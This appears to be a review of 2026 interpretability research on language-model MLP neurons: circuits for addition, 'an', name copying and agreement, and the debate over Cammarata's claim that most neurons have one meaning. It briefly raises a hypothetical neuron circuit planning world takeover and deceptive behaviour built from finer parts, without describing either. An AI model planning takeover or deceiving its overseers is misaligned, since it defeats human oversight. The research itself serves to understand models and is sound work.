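Feucht and colleagues copied part of the residual stream at layer 18 from one prompt into another. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Copying it from a question about August into an unrelated sum tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. When the model answered a question about months wrongly, as with "twenty months after October", the copied vector still gave the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the model could often add the numbers but not convert the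 result to a month. Weekdays fitted the pattern only if Monday counted as 5 rather than 1, which Feucht and colleagues call strange.

To choose which part to copy, the team used distributed alignment search. It learns a few directions in the residual stream such that copying a vector's components along them changes the answer as if the sum itself had changed. If the columns of the matrix $R$ are these directions, a neuron with output weights $v_i$ scores

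$$\omega_i = \frac{\lVert R^\top v_i \rVert}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

A neuron scores 1 if its output lies entirely in these directions and 0 if none of it does. For addition there were 16 directions in a stream of 4,096 coordinates, so a random vector would score about 0.06. The team set the threshold at 0.4 by eye. In layer 18, 28 of 14,336 neurons passed for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All but one of the neurons for the other tasks were among the 28 for addition.

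| Task | Accuracy of the intact model | Only the 28 neurons active in layer 18 | The 28 neurons set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |

The 28 neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution to these tasks. They are not the model's whole method of adding, since all the other layers stayed intact and accuracy without the 28 was still well above chance. They also mattered on reworded questions, although the model did much worse on some of the new wordings even with the 28 in place.

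Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically to the sum. A neuron with period 10, for example, responds similarly to sums of 4, 14 and 24. The neurons fall into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each cluster writes into its own plane of the residual stream. In the plane for period $T$, a sum $n$ corresponds to an angle of $360n/T$ degrees. For $n = 14$ and $T = 10$ the angle is 504 degrees, which is equivalent to 144, and the outputs of the neurons in that cluster add up to a vector pointing in roughly that direction.

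Period 100 alone would separate all the numbers below 100, but 14 and 15 would be only 3.6 degrees apart. With period 2, they are on opposite sides of the circle. Setting the two neurons with period 2 to zero moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

Gating seems to help with the addition. In the task about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons read the starting hour mainly through one set of input weights and the number of hours to add mainly through the other, then multiply the two results. Such products can be used to add angles, since $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$.

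Feucht and colleagues describe a more orderly mechanism than a bag of heuristics, but the two accounts are compatible. A neuron with period 2 follows a rule about even and odd numbers, which Nikankin and colleagues would have counted as a heuristic. Feucht's team adds that neurons with the same period combine to represent one quantity. They studied only addition in one model, and they may have missed neurons with long periods, because when only the 28 neurons were active, accuracy dropped mostly for sums of two large numbers.

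### Searching for groups without choosing a task

Both arithmetic studies started with a chosen task. Shilov and colleagues instead searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly mattered together, then investigated what each group did.

They ran the model on ten million prompts from Wikipedia, educational web pages and mathematical texts, plus about half a million chosen to cover code, other languages and quizzes. At the last token of each prompt, they scored every neuron by

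$$\left| a_i \,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial a_i} \right|,$$

where $\hat y$ is the token the model considers most likely to come next. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. As a check, they ranked the neurons of layer 18 by their average score on Feucht's prompts. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 addition neurons and 14 of the 15 for weekdays.

The team then linked pairs of neurons that appeared in the top five on the same prompts more often than chance would predict. A raw count of shared prompts would mislead, because some neurons are in the top five so often that they coincide with almost everything. If neuron A appears on 10,000 of the ten million prompts and neuron B on 20,000, they would coincide on about 20 prompts by chance, give or take 4 or 5, so 500 coincidences would be a strong link. Two neurons that each appear on a million prompts would coincide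 about 100,000 times by chance, so 500 more would mean little. The team required at least five coincidences and a count at least eight standard deviations above chance.

The team then used the Leiden algorithm to divide this network into groups of strongly linked neurons. They ran it with six values of the setting that controls how tightly knit a group must be, and pooled the results. They discarded groups of more than 128 neurons and set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which had been in the top five on more than 20% of prompts.

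Finally, they tested the groups on about ten million new prompts. They measured damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal probabilities $p$ and the probabilities $q$ after an ablation:

$$D = \sum_w p_w \log\frac{p_w}{q_w}.$$

If the model was certain of a word, $D$ is 0.7 when the ablation lowers that word's probability to 0.5 and 0.2 when it lowers it to 0.82. For each group and prompt, the team looked for a set of layers in which the group passed three tests.

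| Test | Neurons set to zero in those layers | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| The group is necessary | The group | At least 0.7 |
| The layers are necessary | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| The group is sufficient | All except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

Without the test on the layers, a group of neurons could seem sufficient in layers that hardly affect the prediction, because removing the other neurons there would change little.

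### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One of the groups makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel sound. The most closely studied part of this group has six neurons, one in each of six layers between layers 2 and 14. The full group passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an".

To test whether the group matters for "an" in general, the team sampled 8,000 prompts ending in the article without checking whether the group had passed the test on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. If the model had been certain of the next word, a divergence that large would mean the word's probability fell below 1%. Removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. When the team kept the six neurons and four always-on neurons but removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those six layers, the median was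 0.053.

The model did not need the group for a minority of prompts. In a phrase such as "to give you an", it can predict "example" from the common expression alone. Removing all the neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones gave a median of 3.15, less than removing only the group of six. Some of the other neurons may therefore push towards wrong words when the group is missing.

The team then took 100 prompts on which the group had passed, removed all other neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones, and tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons.

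| Neurons of the group left active | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| The one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 contributes the most, preventing most of the damage by itself. But removing it from the full group changes almost nothing, because the others compensate. Shilov and colleagues describe this as weighted voting, in which the model needs enough of the votes but not all of them.

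This is a serious problem for experiments that ablate one neuron at a time. On these prompts, they would make each of the six neurons look unimportant, although together the six decide the prediction. Dai's attribution score would also be close to zero for each of them. Shilov's search can still find such neurons because it takes the top five in each layer, however small their scores are. Checking every combination is possible for six neurons, but a group of 28, like Feucht's, has about 268 million combinations.

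Redundancy varies from group to group. A group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. One prompt describes malware disguised as a file called Delta.exe and ends with "should check the". The model continued with "Delta", but with the seven neurons removed it preferred "location". Removing only neuron 6134 in layer 23 raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so the other six could not compensate. Shilov's team measured the divergence with all neurons outside the group already removed from the tested layers. In the intact model, some of those neurons might partly compensate.

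### How much of the model's behaviour the groups cover

For 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. The same group passed in at least four layers at once for 8.7% of prompts, and in at least twelve for 3.3%. Groups of 16 or fewer neurons passed in at least one layer for 6.7% of prompts.

Some of this coverage is due to chance. In a separate run with one million prompts, the team shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping each group's size and layers the same. The shuffled groups covered about 3% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Some chance successes occur because the tests try many groups and many sets of layers, and a shuffled group can still contain one influential neuron. In the same run, groups built from the most active neurons, without regard to gradients, covered only about 2.7% of prompts, so strong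 activation was a poor guide to which neurons matter together.

A language model sorted the 5,281 groups from one of the six settings that had passed on at least ten prompts.

| Kind of behaviour | Share of groups | Share of the prompts these groups cover |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases, such as "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing particular tokens | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting, such as closing brackets | 9.3% | 19.4% |
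| Vocabulary of a topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing split words | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Few of the groups handle grammar, but each of those applies widely. Retrieval and computation, including arithmetic, make up a small share of both columns. Some of the arithmetic groups also work in ordinary prose. For example, the model continues "43 active cases (40 at the border and" with "three", but removing eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 changes its prediction to "four".

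"Sufficient" here means that ten neurons can stand in for six MLP layers after "an", not that they can predict the next word by themselves. The ablations affect only the MLP neurons in the tested layers, while every attention head and all the other layers work normally.

The team also scored and removed neurons only at the last token. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 at their own positions, and the search would miss them. At each setting, the algorithm places a neuron in only one group, even if it has several functions.

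Nearly 90% of the prompts remain unexplained even by this partial standard. Some of the predictions on these prompts may depend on many neurons at once, and others on small groups that the search missed because relevant prompts were too rare, the scores were inaccurate or the algorithm split the group. Shilov and colleagues therefore do not treat 10.3% as an upper limit. They suggest that a model may have a few neurons dedicated to frequent tasks that need exact answers, such as closing brackets. They have not tested this, and frequent behaviours are also the easiest for their method to find.

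### Fewer neurons for agreement as training continues

A group of neurons in a finished model may have been quite different earlier in training. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), Yao, Boguraev and colleagues tracked subject–verb agreement through training in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and in ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different seeds. Their test sentences had a noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is".

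At each checkpoint, they ranked the neurons at the subject with RelP, the attribution method Arora's team had used. They then counted how many of the top neurons they needed to pass two tests. Setting the neurons to their average activations had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. Giving them their activations from the sentence with the opposite grammatical number ("The keys") had to produce at least half of the shift that changing the word itself produces.

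The models learned agreement within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. Median accuracy across the ten seeds then fell from 96.9% to 91.7% by the end of training, while the number of neurons needed for agreement dropped sharply.

| Model | Step 2,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One billion parameters | 555 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| 410 million, median of eight seeds | 473 | 51 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
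| 410 million, seed 3 | 491 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| 410 million, seed 4 | 446 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

The counts are estimates because the team tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. They also depend on the choice of 50%. At 70%, the count for the larger model rose again at the last checkpoint.

The neurons that remain are mostly ones the model was already using. In the larger model, all 21 neurons from step 18,000 were among the 42 from step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set. In the 410-million-parameter models, a median of 85% of a seed's smallest set was present at every checkpoint after step 8,000. Seeds 3 and 4, whose training loss jumped late in the run, were exceptions. None of the 12 neurons in seed 3's set at step 50,000 was in its final set, and only one of the 35 in seed 4's set at that step was in its final set.

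These overlaps compare checkpoints of the same training run. Yao and colleagues did not match neurons between seeds, so the study doesn't show that different seeds end up with the same agreement neurons. The number of agreement neurons fell in all eight ordinary seeds.

The attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb changed too. In the larger model, two heads in layer 15 did most of this early in training, and a head in layer 13 took over later. Many of the neurons whose signal these heads carried stayed important through the change. The German neuron that Quirke's team followed had also gained influence on predictions that the model could already make. In both cases, measuring only accuracy would have missed the change.

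For the final version of the larger model, the team reduced the mechanism to 18 neurons and the layer 13 head. Ten of the neurons are at the subject and respond to plural nouns but only weakly to singular ones. The other eight are at the last position and adjust the verb, some in the wrong direction. Setting the circuit's activations to their averages removed 78% of the preference for the right verb. Doing the same to the head and all the MLP neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, removed 83%.

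The circuit did almost as well on 80 sentences from Wikipedia and on sentences with relative clauses, but it failed when Yao's team added an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The team picked and pruned the neurons partly by hand and did not aim for a complete account of agreement. For example, they left out the first MLP layer because ablating it damages the model's predictions well beyond agreement.

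### How many earlier neurons one neuron depends on

If groups of a few neurons do recurring jobs, the connections between neurons might be sparse as well. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, tested this in four sizes of GPT-2 and a small Qwen model. Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to a neuron's nonlinearity splits into one term for each earlier neuron and each coordinate of an earlier attention layer's output. If $c_s$ is the activation of component $s$, $u_s$ the vector it writes, $k_i$ the input weights of neuron $i$ and $Z$ the scale in the normalisation step, the term is $c_s\,(k_i \cdot u_s)/Z$. Knittel and Pfister ranked the components by how much this term varies across texts:

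$$R_{s \to i} = (k_i \cdot u_s)^2\, \mathrm{Var}(c_s/Z).$$

Suppose three earlier neurons feed into neuron $i$. The first has a standard deviation of 2 and a dot product of 0.5, so its score is 1. The second has the same dot product but a standard deviation of 0.5, so its score is 0.06. The third has the same standard deviation as the first but a dot product of 0.01, so its score is 0.0004. If the three vary independently, keeping only the first and fixing the others at their averages gives neuron $i$ an input that has a correlation of 0.97 with its true input.

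In the real models, keeping the top 10% of earlier components preserved most neurons' inputs well. With 5%, the approximate inputs could still be used to identify when a neuron was clearly active, with an AUC above 0.9 in most layers. With a random 25%, the AUC in the middle layer of each model was about 0.70 to 0.86. The components that mattered were disproportionately in the layers just before the neuron.

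A neuron in the seventh layer of the smallest GPT-2 receives input from 18,432 earlier neurons and 5,376 attention coordinates, so 10% is still about 2,400 components. Only some neurons are active on any one token, and Knittel and Pfister estimate that if 5% are active, about 0.5% of earlier neurons contribute noticeably, or roughly 90 here. When they also silenced all but the most active 5% of neurons in each earlier layer, the results hardly changed.

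They then applied the restrictions to every neuron in the model at once, so that errors could build up from layer to layer. Perplexity stayed close to normal when they kept a moderate share of the connections. As that share fell, the advantage over keeping the components that vary most began to disappear between 10% and 5% in the two smaller GPT-2 models, at about 15% in the two larger ones, and between 25% and 15% in Qwen, whose gated neurons have two inputs to preserve. The larger and gated models therefore needed more connections, and the largest model tested had only 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment shows that the chosen connections are enough to keep a neuron's activation roughly the same, but other sets might do as well, and the model may not need every connection in the chosen one.

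## Do most neurons have one main meaning? The dispute of 2026

Searching for small groups of neurons makes sense even if each neuron does several jobs. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the American startup Goodfire, made a stronger claim in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on Goodfire's website on 15 October 2026. He wrote that most neurons in modern language models have one main job and that people can usually work out what it is. Shilov and colleagues, also at Goodfire, cite the essay as motivation for studying neurons directly.

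Cammarata had helped establish the view he was now rejecting. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he co-wrote the 2020 study *Zoom In*, on neurons in image models, and later started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes him as writing that he helped propose two explanations of polysemantic neurons: superposition, which puts unrelated things together, and generalisation, which puts similar things together. He writes that, like most of the field, he had favoured superposition, but he now thinks generalisation was "basically right".

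### One meaning with offshoots

His main visual example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years researchers cited it as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata went back to the grid of images he had seen hundreds of times, looked for a single feature they might share, and decided that the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. It also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables activate the neuron but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

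The dobermann and the snail are the more useful part of this evidence, because it is easy to find an explanation that only has to fit the images at hand. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball, a writer who works at OpenAI, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. These seem unrelated, but Italy produces all of them. If the neuron did not respond to pasta and leather shoes, which Italy also produces, "made in Italy" would be the wrong explanation even though it fits the list.

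Cammarata calls the process behind such neurons recursive generalisation. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern, then during training extends to related patterns, and from those to others. His text example is a neuron that detected "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call it polysemantic.

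Ordinary training can produce an offshoot of this kind. As a toy example, suppose one coordinate of the residual stream records whether the current word contains "iy" and another records whether the text is about doing one's own repairs. The vector is $(1, 1)$ for "diy" and $(0, 1)$ for "do it yourself". A ReLU neuron with input weights $(1, 0)$ and bias $-0.5$ has activation 0.5 on "diy" and 0 on the full phrase. If a stronger activation on "diy" would improve the model's predictions, training moves the weights in the direction of that input, say to $(1.75, 0.75)$. With the bias held fixed for simplicity, the neuron then has activation $0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$ on "do it yourself", even though no training step adjusted it for that phrase.

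The toy case does not rule out superposition, though. The same step would attach an unrelated phrase if its vector happened to overlap with the one for "diy". The two accounts differ on whether the meanings that share a neuron are related, and on the order in which the neuron acquires them. If recursive generalisation is right, saved checkpoints should show the neuron responding to the core pattern before the offshoots, with each new meaning close to an existing one.

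The relation between the texts a neuron responds to can be hard to see. In a large commercial model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses containing Base64 text. When he decoded the addresses he found words with "pr", and he reports that the Bengali also led back to "pr". A simple spelling match would not be enough, because Base64 encodes three characters at a time and the encoding of "pr" depends on its position. "Pro" in lowercase becomes "cHJv" and "pre" becomes "cHJl", but "xpr" becomes "eHBy". Either the neuron responds to something that earlier layers have already partly decoded, or it has learned several spellings separately.

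Cammarata lists five possible reasons why a neuron might look polysemantic. Researchers may have poor tools, or may interpret the results poorly. The network may have learned badly because of its architecture or training data. The neuron may have developed additional meanings related to its main one, or the network may really have used it for unrelated things because they rarely occur together. He thinks the last is seldom the cause, and that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron".

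Some earlier findings still look like the last kind. For example, the "prime factors" neuron in the smallest Pythia model responded to many phrases with no obvious idea in common. A defender of the claim could argue that the model learned badly because it has only 70 million parameters. That is plausible, and it would limit the claim to larger models, where Cammarata also makes it most strongly.

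Even if every neuron had one meaning, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the model. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes superposition from neurons having several meanings. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, which all write into a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 directions in that stream can be perpendicular to one another, so the outputs of most neurons must overlap with those of others, whatever each neuron means.

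### The audits of GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B

Cammarata randomly sampled 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model OpenAI had used in 2023, and judged that about 70% had just one main meaning. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

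A neuron pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Qwen's neurons are gated, so their activations can be negative, and Cammarata counted the two sides separately. This choice is sensible, and Transluce had done the same for Llama, but it makes the result look better than counting whole neurons would. For example, Transluce's neuron for "east coast" and the Pacific Northwest has two meanings, one on each pole. If 90% of positive poles and 90% of negative poles have one main job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job on both sides. This matters little in GPT-2 XL, because its GELU activations never fall below about −0.17.

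The numbers of 2023 and 2026 come from different measurements.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, GPT-2 XL | Cammarata, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the figure counts | Neurons | Neurons | Poles |
| Test | Correlation between simulated and real activations | Judgement that there is one main meaning | Judgement that there is one main job |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The 1.7% was the share of neurons whose descriptions passed a cut-off score, apparently 0.7, though news reports set it beside the later figures as the share that Cammarata had once interpreted. A neuron can have one clear meaning and still have a description that fails this test. Suppose a neuron has activation 10 on 10 tokens out of 100 and 0 on the rest. If its description is slightly too broad, the simulation might predict 10 on those tokens and on 10 others. The correlation would then be 0.67, just below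 the cut-off, but most readers would still say they knew what the neuron was for.

Mowshowitz makes the same point about the headline comparison, writing that there was no like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%. The closest comparison is the rise from 1.7% to about 70% on GPT-2 XL, where the model stayed the same but the tools and the test changed. So the rise does not show that understanding improved fortyfold. It does suggest that many neurons that scored badly in 2023 could have been understood with better tools, which would fit the low scores that human-written descriptions also got at the time.

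How Cammarata judged the neurons matters more than how many he sampled, since with 500 neurons chance alone would move a figure of 70% by only about four points in either direction. He worked with modern AI tools, according to the Hindustan Times, and left the technical account of the language-model experiments to a companion paper. In the essay, he says that when he is stuck looking for a neuron's meaning, he asks how he would describe it to someone else without using groups of nouns. If a neuron seems to have two or three meanings, he advises counting them as a single group, on the grounds that the network has put them together for a reason.

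This is a good way to come up with hypotheses but a lenient test, because a researcher who looks for one thing that unites a set of examples will tend to find something. Bolukbasi's annotators had found patterns about as often for random directions in BERT as for single coordinates. A figure of 70% or 90% would mean much more if the same judge had also rated random directions from the same layer for comparison, without knowing which were neurons. It would also help to know how often two judges working separately agreed.

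Some meanings are very narrow, which makes this worse. Cammarata describes a neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative, and he says that neurons for feelings or social cues like this are among the most common he found. Such a description might be exactly right, but it is hard to check, since two readers could easily disagree about whether a product review expresses righteousness or plain satisfaction.

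### How loose "one meaning" is

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the sparse-probing study of Pythia, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he objected that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

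In the "do it yourself" neuron, each step in the chain is reasonable, but the last meaning lacks the property that defined the first, and a long enough chain could connect almost anything. The same activations could be counted as one meaning with two offshoots or as three meanings. Cammarata replies, in effect, that a network need not follow human categories. In his view, the meanings sit together because the network treats them as similar, and he thinks the obstacle to understanding networks would be arbitrary mixing. This is a fair defence if the relation between the meanings helps to predict what else the neuron responds to. If people can see the relation only after listing the neuron's examples, the looser definition gains nothing.

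Much of the gap between the audits and NeuronScope, a method for writing several descriptions per neuron that Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, comes from different definitions. Liu and colleagues assume that polysemanticity is widespread, and their method produced more than two descriptions per neuron in Qwen3-4B, a smaller relative of the model Cammarata audited. But Cammarata would presumably count NeuronScope's six descriptions of one Llama neuron, all about computer code, as one main job. Cammarata's claim that larger models learn narrower neurons might explain some of the remaining gap, but the two studies differ in too many ways to test it.

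A neuron with one meaning can also have many uses. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (November 2026) tested whether a language model keeps general patterns, such as the tipping point, separate from the topics it applies them to. The researchers found groups of 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the model's 1.1 million, and set them to zero at every token. They compared each group with a random one that had at least as many neurons in every layer.

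One text describes an ecosystem collapsing, and another describes a legislature gridlocking like a material that jams. Silencing the neurons for the tipping point made the model lose the pattern but still recognise the field, and silencing the neurons for the field had the opposite effect. However, the vast majority of neurons contributed to several patterns or topics. This doesn't refute Cammarata, because a neuron that responds only to words for sudden change would be useful in texts about ecosystems, markets and politics. But it means that a researcher could not use a list of single meanings to work out which of the model's abilities depend on a given neuron.

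Cammarata has doubts about the question. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he writes that he used to think of neurons as nouns and now thinks of them as control flow, the part of a program that decides what runs next. A neuron often opens or closes a region of the network, and on this view it is better to ask what the neuron lets through and what it keeps out. This fits other researchers' findings about neurons that switch attention heads on and off. The view fits poorly with an audit that measures success by the share of neurons with one main job, since a neuron can have a large effect without a clear meaning, or a clear meaning without much effect.

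### Weak activations and the November follow-up

Cammarata's claim is about a neuron's main job, and it allows for small offshoots and some use of weak activations. Weak activations can still add up to more than strong ones, as in the hypothetical neuron for dates. If the weak ones follow no pattern that a person can name, "dates" correctly describes the neuron's main job but doesn't cover everything the neuron does.

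In November 2026 Curt Tigges, Matthew Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. According to Shilov and colleagues, Tigges's team gave evidence that the model computes with few neurons at a time. Tigges's team analysed subcircuits, the smaller pieces of computation that neurons take part in, to work out each neuron's role, then wrote concise descriptions that can predict and simulate strong activations.

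Studying a neuron's place in a computation improves on reading the texts that activate it, because OpenAI's descriptions left out the neuron's effect on the output. But strong activations are the easy ones to explain. Huang's team had found frequent errors even in OpenAI's highest-scoring descriptions, so a description can predict a neuron's strong activations accurately and still miss much of its activity. The objection about weak activations therefore stands.

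The choice of model makes one more control necessary. The model's name follows Alibaba's convention for mixture-of-experts models, which divide each MLP layer into many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few of them on each token. This model uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. A neuron is silent whenever the model does not choose its expert, so a description of the expert can be mistaken for a description of the neuron. Suppose the model chooses an expert for all computer code and nothing else, code makes up 5% of tokens, and a neuron in that expert is equally active on a fifth of the code tokens and inactive on the rest. The description "code" would then have a correlation of 0.44 with the neuron's activations, and the same correlation with those of any other neuron in the expert that is active equally often. A fair test would compare each neuron's description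 with those of other neurons in the same expert and measure how much better it does.

### Readable neurons and a complete account

Nanda's other worry applies even if the audits are right and the descriptions are precise. As the Hindustan Times reports it, understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

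A single MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons and so about 103 million pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups or other layers. Labeling each neuron does not show which combinations matter. For example, the importance of the six neurons that handle the word after "an" appears only when several of them are removed together.

Cammarata replies that understanding some neurons makes the others easier to understand. He compares the work to a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, where each solved piece limits what its neighbours can be, and he expects this to be easier in larger models because their neurons have narrower meanings. He therefore thinks mapping the whole network may be simpler than looking for one vague concept in it. "Deception", for example, may be a useful place to start, but he expects deceptive behaviour to be made of finer parts that nobody would know to look for.

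His full argument has four steps, and some are better supported than others. The first is that networks learn by one principle, generalisation, nearly everywhere. The second is that, with modern models and tools, the study of neurons goes better than most people expect. The third is that understanding gets easier as more is mapped. The fourth, which he marks as highly speculative, is that a network's own mechanisms might be most of what researchers need. The audits are relevant to the second step, and to the first only if the offshoots really are related. Comparing the third step to a crossword is only encouraging, because a wrong answer in a crossword also constrains its neighbours.

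Even at Goodfire, not everyone expects neurons to be enough. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, the company's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says he considers MLP layers fairly sparse and tractable already, but expects researchers to need other methods for the residual stream and attention. This is a modest claim about neurons and easier to defend than Cammarata's, since MLP layers do only part of a transformer's computation.

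### Reactions and evidence from outside Goodfire

The essay drew much more attention than most interpretability work. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history and predicted that it would lower even Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. Yudkowsky, who has warned of that outcome for many years, replied with a pointed parable and did not accept the essay's conclusions. Mowshowitz reads him as lowering his estimate slightly.

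Another commentator, Evžen Wybitul, said that OpenAI staff from outside the field were ecstatic, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, called the essay fine. Ball's article is sympathetic, but he says Cammarata may well be wrong, or right about the discovery and wrong about what it means.

Cammarata was more careful than some of his admirers. He called the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audit preliminary. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that he also distinguished between observations, proposed explanations and speculation.

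Still, the essay, its audits and the November follow-up are all Goodfire's own reports, published on its website. The company, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, stands to benefit from the idea that people can understand neural networks. That makes outside checks more valuable, though it is no reason to dismiss the results. Two of the other studies that seem to support the neuron view are not fully independent either. Shilov's team works at Goodfire, and the paper on 28 addition neurons shares two authors, Thomas McGrath and Owen Lewis, with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.

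The strongest outside support comes from Arora and colleagues, none of whom wrote the Goodfire papers. Their comparison of neuron circuits with SAE circuits, accepted at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, supports Cammarata's advice to begin with neurons, but it does not estimate how many neurons have one meaning.
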